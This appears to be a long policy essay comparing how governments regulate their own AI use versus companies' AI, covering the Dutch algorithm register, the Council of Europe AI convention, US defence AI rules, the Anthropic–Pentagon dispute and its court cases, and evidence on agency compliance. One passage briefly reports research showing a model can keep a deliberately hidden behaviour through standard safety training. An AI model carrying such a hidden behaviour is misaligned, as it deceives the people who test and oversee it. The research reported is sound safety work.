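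A rights assessment might still have helped with the part the model did play. Officials would have had to write down which groups the model could harm, and a reader could have asked what nationality had to do with fraud. But the office was already breaking data protection law by using nationality this way, so it might have ignored an inconvenient assessment, as the officials behind Robodebt ignored legal advice.

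The scandal also shows why mistakes by the state can be worse than the same mistakes by a company. A bank that wrongly suspects a customer can close her account, but she can look for another bank, and the first bank would normally need a court's help to collect a disputed debt. Dutch parents had nowhere else to claim childcare benefit, and the office that accused them could recover the money from their other benefits without going to court first.

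### The Dutch algorithm register

In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms with just over 100 entries. Ministries, agencies, provinces and municipalities can all add to it. Government guidance gives priority to high-risk AI and to other algorithms that significantly affect people, including those that only follow rules written by people. Canada's directive also covers such software, but the AI Act generally excludes it. Public bodies can leave out algorithms if publication would harm criminal investigations, defence or intelligence work.

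When the register started, there was no general legal duty to use it. Ministries agreed to add their most important algorithms by the end of 2025, but no regulator could fine a ministry that didn't.

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the government's public algorithm register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not assessed the risks or could not show that they had.

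The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was. The survey included experiments not yet in use and other systems with little effect on the public. It also left out the municipalities and simple algorithms that made up much of the register. But the survey was the only independent check on how much was missing, and it showed that people could not rely on the register to find out whether a central government body used AI on them.

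From December 2027, the AI Act will require Dutch public bodies to register their high-risk systems in the EU database. This requirement will not cover the fixed-rule algorithms in the Dutch register. Police and border systems will be listed in a section of the EU database that the public can't see.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, after negotiations that also included the EU and eleven non-member countries, among them the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI.

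The convention's principles, such as transparency, equality and accountability, apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Countries also have to make remedies available and assess risks. For all other companies, each country that joins must address the risks either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which it will do. The convention doesn't require those measures to be laws.

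The United States wanted this choice. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the US, supported by the UK, Canada and Japan, had pushed to limit the treaty to public bodies unless a country opted to include companies. The European Commission resisted, and the final wording was a compromise. None of the four countries had a general law on companies' AI, so covering companies fully would have committed them to rules their legislatures had not passed.

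Civil society groups objected to what they called a blank exemption for technology companies. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, also regretted that the text treated the two sectors differently. Critics mainly argued that a person's rights need the same protection whether a ministry or a company uses the software. Supporters of the different treatment could reply that a treaty without the United States would not reach many of the largest AI companies. That reply was reasonable in 2024, when the United States signed, but the US has not ratified the treaty, and a signature alone does not bind it to the treaty's obligations.

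The critics also disliked the exemptions for the state. Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect human rights law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Its strictest rules are for public authorities, but these exemptions cover the fields where those authorities have the most power over people.

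The UK, Norway, Israel, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 (Irish Tech News). Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, according to a list kept by the Dutch government (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania signed in June 2026.

The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe (2026)). Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, which records changes to the treaty's membership, shows no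 other ratification up to the end of June 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty then still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

The EU and Ukraine have made opposite choices about companies. When Ukraine signed the convention in May 2025, it declared that it would take "other appropriate measures", without saying what they would be. The EU declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies that sell or use AI in its territory. The EU's commitment is stronger, but it postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems less than two months after ratifying the convention.

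## Defence and national security: where the state asks less of itself

The US has a counterpart to the EU's exemption for defence. M-25-21, the memorandum that sets minimum practices for US agencies, does not apply to AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these systems by their function, such as gathering intelligence, commanding troops or being an integral part of a weapon. Ordinary office software, such as payroll, generally doesn't count.

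The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, would have to apply the minimum practices if it used AI to rank applicants for an accounting job, just as the Agriculture Department would. But neither the Defense Department nor any intelligence agency has to publish an inventory of its AI use cases, even for office systems. An internal count in 2021 found 685 AI projects at the Defense Department, and there is no public list of what they have become.

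No company carries out air strikes, so the rules for weapons are most naturally compared with those for the government's own civilian agencies. Surveillance rules can be compared with those for companies, because companies track people too. In December 2024 the FTC accused Gravy Analytics, a firm that trades in phone location data, of selling records of people's visits to places such as clinics and churches. The resulting order bars the firm from selling sensitive location data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement, so an intelligence agency may be able to buy records that an advertiser can't.

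### Rules for weapons and for intelligence

The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

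That standard is looser than requiring a human to approve each shot. If a drone searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds, the commander who chose the area, hour and type of target might have exercised enough judgement, even though nobody approved the individual attacks.

Developers must test an autonomous weapon realistically, and military lawyers must check that it complies with the law of war. Senior officials have to approve most of these weapons twice, before development and before use in the field. They don't have to approve some defensive weapons, such as a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship while a sailor supervises it. The deputy secretary can also waive the approvals when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to people.

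For other AI in national security systems, President Biden signed a memorandum in October 2024. The framework published with it is the counterpart of the civilian rules, and it prohibits some uses outright. Agencies may not, for example:

- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights
- infer someone's religion or political views from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike with AI that nobody has rigorously tested or that trained staff do not oversee
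- remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Some of the other prohibitions add little because they cover only conduct that is already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. For high-impact uses, which include identifying someone as a suspected terrorist, agencies must assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and monitor it. The framework has the same "principal basis" test as the civilian rules, with the same weakness, and chief AI officers can grant waivers.

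The executive can change both documents by itself. The 2023 text of the directive still applied in late February 2026, when OpenAI quoted it in a contract with the department. The status of the 2024 memorandum is less clear. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had commissioned it and told officials to review everything done under that order. By early 2026 the White House had not announced the memorandum's withdrawal. But in an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism", and let a group of officials waive requirements not set by statute.

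### Who can inspect

Agencies must list their high-impact national security uses of AI, but they send the list to the White House instead of publishing it. Congressional committees can demand classified briefings. Congress has also required the Defense Department to report any change to Directive 3000.09 and, each year until 2029, to report on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Inspectors general and GAO can audit, although GAO has had trouble getting access to intelligence agencies.

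Some of these checks have weakened. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that independently tests major weapons to cut its staff by about half, to 46. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when the president removed three members. There is no public register, and people usually cannot find out whether a system was used on them, so almost all checking depends on officials with a security clearance.

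### A supplier that wanted limits

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to limit the military's use of AI, and the government refused the limits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the defence department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

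The department did not at first treat the limits as a danger. While the limits applied, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two limits. Hegseth's January strategy then required "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services.

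On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from government systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is indispensable.

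Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). So the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should set the limits. Hegseth said a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested calling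 the company in real time if the department needed an exception.

That would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. The department also had a good argument about control, because voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the military's business but should not keep control over lawful uses of technology that the military depends on.

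Yet "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. No US statute generally bans autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Surveillance law also has a large gap. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. An agency that takes this view could consider it lawful to buy location data from millions of phones and have AI profile each owner.

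OpenAI accepted the department's wording on the day the talks with Anthropic failed. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit changes if the policy does. OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, so the department was willing to accept some limits in writing.

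### The government's response and two court cases

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Defense Department had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even dealings unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Jones Walker, a law firm, explains that the first applies to defence procurement and the second to the whole federal government, and that challenges under the second go directly to an appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

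| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| **What Anthropic challenged** | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on business dealings and the defence designation | The government-wide statute's designation |
| **First ruling** | 26 March: actions blocked for the time being | 8 April: designation stays in force during the case |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: actions unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
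| **Next step** | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the defence statute did not apply. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose penalties this broad.

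The statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude performing tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

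The courts also viewed the facts differently. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. That evidence addresses the fear of interference during a battle, but a company could still train its next model to refuse certain tasks. The department tests each new model before use, though tests can miss hidden behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers showed that a model could keep a deliberately hidden behaviour through standard safety training. This risk applies to every developer and doesn't show that Anthropic planned anything of the kind.

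As of early December 2026, Anthropic's position depends on which customer is involved. The Washington ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and ban its use in defence work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Officials had planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Unless a higher court overturns it, the California ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider ban on business dealings. Under the same ruling, the agencies that Lin found had broken the law cannot carry out the president's order, but any agency can still end a contract for lawful reasons.

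As of 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

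Anthropic's terms would have been a poor safeguard for the public even if they had stayed in place. No outsider could have checked whether the department obeyed them, and the company could not see what happened on classified systems. The terms mattered because neither Congress nor the department had set firm limits on those two uses.

### The purchasing clause for civilian agencies

The government nearly extended the "any lawful use" demand to civilian purchasing. On 6 March 2026, a week after the president's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across government can use, published a draft clause for AI systems. Suppliers would have had to grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose", overriding any conflicting commercial terms, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The draft would also have barred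 a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the veterans' department. The tool runs on a large developer's model, which the firm uses under standard terms it cannot negotiate. The firm would have had to guarantee that the developer complied with the whole clause. If the developer's policy prohibited certain uses, the firm would have been responsible for a restriction it could not remove.

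GSA dropped both provisions in a revised draft on 17 June. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, says the new licence covers only the contract's purposes and scope of work, and only commercially available features. Suppliers could therefore keep their ordinary usage policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that GSA also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. The June draft was still a proposal, and GSA asked for comments on it. The revision did not affect Hegseth's instruction for defence contracts.

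### The school strike in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began the day after the president's order against Anthropic, an air strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help staff find and choose targets, had helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether AI put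 the school on a target list, failed to flag an old record or played no part in the error. The case shows that having a human make the final decision doesn't guarantee a correct target, because a reviewer who relies on an outdated record can repeat its mistake. The pace of the strikes doesn't establish that reviewers were careless or rushed, because many teams work at once and nobody has published how long any of them spent on the school.

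### Secrecy, speed and the law of war

Secrecy is a sound reason for not publishing full details. From a register entry for a model that recognises tanks, an enemy could learn which sensors it depends on and how to fool it. But the department could publish how many high-impact systems it uses, how many have waivers and how many failed a test, without naming any of them. There is a precedent, since M-24-10 required such totals for Defense Department systems outside national security. Secrecy is an even weaker reason to keep a system from inspectors with security clearance.

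The argument from speed also applies only to some cases. A ship's crew has seconds to respond to a missile and can't consult a review board, which supports the directive's exception for such defences. But the crew's system can be tested years before an attack. Planners who use software to list buildings to attack usually have more time, and they could catch an error such as an outdated map by checking a second source.

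Military officials can also point out that the laws of war already bind them. Commanders have to distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. These duties apply whatever software they use, and a serious violation can be a war crime, which carries far heavier penalties than anything in the civilian memoranda. Superiors can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent them.

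This is the best part of the defence, but it deals mainly with crimes, while impact assessments and testing exist to catch honest mistakes before they hurt anyone. A commander who honestly trusts an outdated database may have committed no crime. The military generally investigates its own strikes, and US law largely bars claims for damages over combat, so the family of a child killed in Minab has less chance of a hearing than an American whose benefit claim a model has wrongly flagged. The law of war also does not regulate surveillance of Americans in peacetime, one of the two uses over which Anthropic and the department disagreed.

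Lighter publication rules for defence are easier to justify than lighter inspection. Congress has accepted this principle for autonomous weapons by requiring annual reports, which it can read in classified form. Those reports don't have to cover software that recommends targets for a human to approve, although the military already uses such software on a large scale.

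## What the gap shows about officials' beliefs

In North America, Australia and the UK, civilian departments have more AI-specific duties than most companies, while the armed forces have wide exemptions. The table compares the main rules.

| | Covers | Requires | Who checks | On a breach | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal agencies** | AI that is a principal basis for significant decisions | Seven minimum practices, public inventory | Agency's chief AI officer, later auditors | Agency must stop using the system | Pilots, waivers, national security |
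| **US lenders** | Credit decisions, with or without AI | Reasons for refusal, no discrimination | Bank examiners, courts | Penalties and damages | Some blocked card purchases |
| **New York City employers** | Hiring tools that outweigh other criteria | Yearly outside bias audit, notice | City, mostly after complaints | Fines of up to $1,500 a day | Tools that only advise |
| **Texas agencies** | AI that controls access to services | Inventory, risk assessment, notice | State IT department | Court order to stop | Preparatory tasks |
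| **Texas companies** | AI in general | No intentional discrimination | Attorney general | Up to $200,000 per violation | Some insurers and banks |
| **Canadian departments** | Software that makes or supports decisions about clients | Published assessment, safeguards by level | Department itself, peer reviewers at higher levels | No fine | Tax agency, armed forces, older systems |
| **Australian agencies** | AI uses that meet any of five criteria | Register, named owner, impact assessment | Digital Transformation Agency | No fine | Defence, intelligence |
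| **Canadian and Australian companies** | No general AI statute | General law, voluntary guidance | General regulators, courts | Penalties under general law | Varies by law |
| **UK departments** | Tools that influence decisions or deal with the public | Published record | Readers of the register | No fine | Police, councils, sensitive details |
| **UK companies and public bodies** | Significant decisions by software alone | Information, human review on request | Data protection regulator | Fines of £17.5 million or more | Decisions with real human involvement |
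| **EU public bodies, from December 2027** | Listed high-risk uses | Oversight, notice, rights assessment, registration | National regulator | National law decides | Defence, hidden entries for police and borders |
| **EU companies, from December 2027** | Listed high-risk uses | Oversight and notice, plus a rights assessment for some | National regulator | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Older systems |
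| **US military** | Autonomous weapons | Realistic testing, legal review, senior approval | Defence officials, Congress | No outside penalty | Urgent needs, software that only recommends targets |

Officials require their own staff to list, test and supervise AI, which suggests they think it can do harm. A hiring model doesn't become safer when a company buys it, so if officials ask less of companies, they probably have some reason other than a belief that companies' AI is safe.

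The gap between the two sets of rules doesn't by itself show that officials hold inconsistent views. Different people often write the two sets. The Office of Management and Budget wrote the rules for US agencies, but only Congress could write equivalent ones for companies. Officials could also sincerely believe that the same software does more harm in government hands, because a benefits agency can take away a person's only income.

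Better evidence comes from governments that proposed rules for both sectors and then abandoned the ones for companies. Australian ministers, the Canadian government and Capriglione in Texas all wrote that companies' AI needed new rules. When Australia and Texas dropped their proposals, officials cited the strength of existing law or the burden on business, not new evidence that the AI was safe.

Five other explanations might account for the gap, and the cases offer a test of each.

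### Legal power and speed

If the need for legislation explained everything, the gap would close wherever the government had a majority and enough time.

The explanation fits the US federal government well. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, only 11% of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, while 43% expected it to pass protections for children online. The explanation also fits American local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, note that most early city and county policies, such as Boston's, dealt with government's own use of AI.

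Legal power helps explain why governments tend to make rules for their own departments first, but not why they so often fail to make rules for companies afterwards. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on companies' AI that he could have signed into law. The British and Australian governments had the votes to legislate but did not.

### Duties to people who cannot leave

People can't switch benefits agencies the way they can switch banks. If that is why officials regulate their own AI more strictly, the strictest rules should apply to police, prisons, borders and the armed forces, which people are least able to avoid.

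Safeguards are mostly weaker for police, border and national security systems. Britain's transparency standard leaves out police forces, the EU hides police and border systems from the public, and the US minimum practices don't apply to national security systems. Exceptions include the EU's limits on live facial recognition by police. Colorado also paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools in 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026).

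The explanation works better for ordinary public services. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a 2016 French law that requires officials to tell people when an algorithm has automated an administrative decision about them, and lets those people appeal to a human. The EU's rights assessment reflects similar reasoning, since it covers private hospitals as well as public bodies.

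Officials who exempt police systems from the rules must either give these special duties less weight in policing or see less risk there. Wanting secrecy for the police is compatible with believing in the duties, but it wouldn't explain the exemption.

### Opposition from business

If business opposition is the main cause of the gap, we would expect lawmakers to cut back rules for companies where the affected firms are well organised, and to pass rules for agencies more easily because fewer firms oppose them. Texas fits this pattern closely. Business groups attacked the first bill, and its replacement moved the detailed duties from companies to government.

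Jacobson and colleagues examined two Colorado bills that allow a closer test. In 2021 legislators debated whether to make insurers test their algorithms for unfair discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The vote split along party lines. Only two witnesses opposed the 2022 facial recognition bill, one from a security industry group and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. Six academics supported it, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill.

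Opposition from insurers made the insurance bill more partisan, but Democrats controlled the legislature and passed it anyway. Legislators also argued much more about racial discrimination, which was already a partisan subject, in the insurance debate than in the other one.

Businesses sometimes want rules for the software governments use. In 2019, Idaho required public access to the workings of tools that estimate whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the law. Its members make money when defendants need bail, so software that helped courts release more people without bail threatened their business.

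Business opposition does not always stop legislation. In the first half of 2026, fourteen states where one party held both the governorship and the legislature, eight Republican and six Democratic, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Business opposition therefore explains the retreat in Texas better than it explains the overall pattern. Lobbying can also change what legislators believe. A legislator who learns from lobbyists that a bill would cover auto-correct may drop it because she now thinks it is badly written.

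### Blame for public failures

A minister may lose office if their department's software wrongly accuses thousands of people, which gives governments a reason to control the software they use. If this is why governments adopt internal rules, those rules should follow scandals and cover whatever went wrong.

The Netherlands fits this pattern, as its government opened an algorithm register less than two years after the cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The register includes simple rule-based software. In Idaho, a smaller failure drew interest to the bill on pretrial tools. The American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Jacobson and colleagues found that the example interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill.

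Australia does not fit the blame explanation well, although its Robodebt scandal was one of the worst. Its AI policy probably would not have covered Robodebt, and the government still hasn't passed the law on automated decisions that the royal commission recommended. Canada's 2019 directive and the 2020 US order did not follow a federal failure on that scale. Blame can speed up a rule or affect its contents, but governments also write internal rules without it.

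### Trust in markets and existing law

Ministers give this reason most openly. In a written answer in February 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament that AI should nearly always be regulated at the point where organisations use it, which in practice leaves regulation to each sector's regulator. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has urged states to rely on existing law and warned against "inflexible, burdensome regulations", according to Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*.

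If officials trust existing law, they should also think regulators can apply it. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 108 British MPs for Appraise, an AI policy network, only 6% thought existing regulators had the necessary skills or expertise (UKTN, *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*, 2023). Regulators may have improved since, but the government was relying on them at the time and still is.

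Trust in existing law also doesn't explain why departments need extra rules, since privacy and discrimination law usually binds them too. Competition could justify some of the difference, since it disciplines companies but not departments, and a bank that treats its customers badly can lose them. But it does less to protect job applicants, because an employer that wrongly rejects one may never find out and loses no sales.

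The chatbot laws also count against trust in markets as an explanation, because legislatures in eight Republican-controlled states chose to regulate those products. Trust in markets may still explain why some officials are easily persuaded to drop a rule that business opposes. Business opposition and legal power together explain more of the American cases than any other explanation does, but explaining the British and Australian cases also requires assuming that ministers found the argument for relying on existing law convincing, or at least convenient.

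### What officials have said in surveys

Surveys offer more direct evidence of belief, though most have small samples or ask about AI in general. In an anonymous poll of 40 Ohio legislators on 2 March 2026, about 38% were undecided on whether government should use AI more. Only 8% of Republicans, and no Democrats, thought that nobody should regulate AI, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The percentages fit a sample of 25 Republicans and 15 Democrats, so the 8% is probably two people.

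British MPs seem to worry most about harms that departments' rules barely address. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, reports a survey in which 102 MPs chose the argument against wider use of AI that they thought would most persuade MPs. In the first quarter of 2026, 59% chose a safety or security argument, either that AI helps criminals and hostile states or that it could do unpredictable, large-scale harm. Only 5% chose surveillance and bias. MPs were judging what persuades their colleagues, so the result doesn't directly measure their own views. But it may help explain why Labour promised a law on the most powerful models rather than on software that screens tenants.

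Aides to members of the US Congress also favour regulation. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, February 2026) reports that 57% of those surveyed preferred a combination of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, an undated article on a survey by the same pollster, reports that 77% of Republicans' aides and 96% of Democrats' aides thought government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. The article gives no sample size, and its headline figure of 86% is the average of the two parties' results.

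Hatz and colleagues ran larger surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% of 524 officials in 2022 to 74% of 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%.

The same surveys also asked about specific policies in both sectors. Across both years, 55% of officials supported stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, and 52% supported bias audits for AI used in hiring. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so about 340 answered each question, and a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The results therefore don't clearly show that officials wanted tougher rules for courts than for employers. Although 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, more officials opposed a ban on police facial recognition than supported one.

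Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 7,355 they invited, 129 responded (about 2%), so legislators interested in AI may be overrepresented. Among respondents, 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 45% said they would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

| Share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits | Democrats | Republicans |
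|---|---|---|
| **Police use of AI** | 51% | 18% |
| **Autonomous weapons** | 65% | 29% |
| **Personalised recommendations, for example on social media** | 53% | 48% |

The Republicans were much more worried about social media recommendations than about police AI or autonomous weapons. Looser rules for police and defence would match their assessment of the risk, so no hidden motive is needed to explain them. But such exemptions would conflict with the stated beliefs of many of the Democrats.

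The surveys support the view that weak rules for companies don't usually come from a belief that companies' AI is safe. They give much less support to the idea that officials think government AI is more dangerous. Supporting "regulation" in a survey is also easy. In the state survey, 96% of legislators supported the careful management of AI, but many would presumably object to a bill that named the companies that had to pay for it.

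### When agencies don't follow the rules

A rule is better evidence of concern when the officials who make it must give something up, such as money for inspectors or the use of a helpful system. Many AI measures require less. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classified AI bills in US state legislatures and found that one in four was purely procedural, such as a bill to set up a task force or commission a study. Such bills may lead to rules later, but they also let legislators show concern without deciding anything.

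Binding rules can demand almost as little of governments as nonbinding ones if nobody checks compliance. California's agencies reported no high-risk systems, and most US entries for high-impact systems in use lacked some required safeguard information. Sanders and Schneier add that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently and usually describe a system in one sentence. For example, they note that the Department of Veterans Affairs had not classified a planned tool for assessing suicide risk among callers to a veterans' crisis line as high-impact.

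Poor compliance with a safeguard shows that it has not become a priority for the people using the software, or for those who could make them comply. It does not prove that the officials who wrote it were insincere, because other people have to carry it out. OMB, for example, can believe strongly in testing while a fraud team with a deadline sees it as a delay.

Pollution law is a useful analogy because it applies the same standards to public and private facilities. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for facility differences such as size or water source, and for income and poverty in the surrounding county.

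| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach of clean air rules** | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| **High-priority clean air violation** | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| **Drinking water health violations** | 14% more | Yes |
| **Drinking water monitoring violations** | 29% more | Yes |
| **Any punitive measure after a clean air breach** | About 1% less likely | No |
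| **Fine after a clean air breach** | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| **Formal action after a drinking water violation** | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make some small differences look large. The gap was about one percentage point for both clean air measures. The monitoring violations are probably the most relevant to AI rules. They concern paperwork and testing, such as failing to take enough water samples, and depend more on management than on the quality of a local river.

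Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to incentives. A private utility can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money. A regulator can't realistically close a city's only water utility, and a fine takes money from the public it is meant to protect. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several legal and administrative battles over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

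When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the Clean Air Act, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They argue that their non-significant enforcement results still count because the data cover nearly all the relevant facilities, but chance also affects which violations occur and which ones regulators pursue. An earlier study of water utilities concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as consistent with theirs. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, and suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies instead.

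AI rules differ from environmental rules in ways that could make agencies less likely to comply. A laboratory can measure a contaminant in water, but there is no equally simple test for whether an official really considered a fraud score. Environmental regulators also inspect from outside, while most agencies in the AI cases largely check themselves. So a department with more duties on paper may not protect people better than a company with fewer duties and a regulator willing to fine it.

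### Should the state meet a higher standard?

Apart from what officials believe, there is a moral argument for stricter rules on government. The state can imprison people, deport them and take money from their benefits or tax refunds. People can't opt out of its authority, and they pay for its software through their taxes. It therefore owes them reasons for its decisions and a way to challenge them. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme similarly argues in his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that safeguards have to apply "where public power is exercised, not only where markets are regulated".

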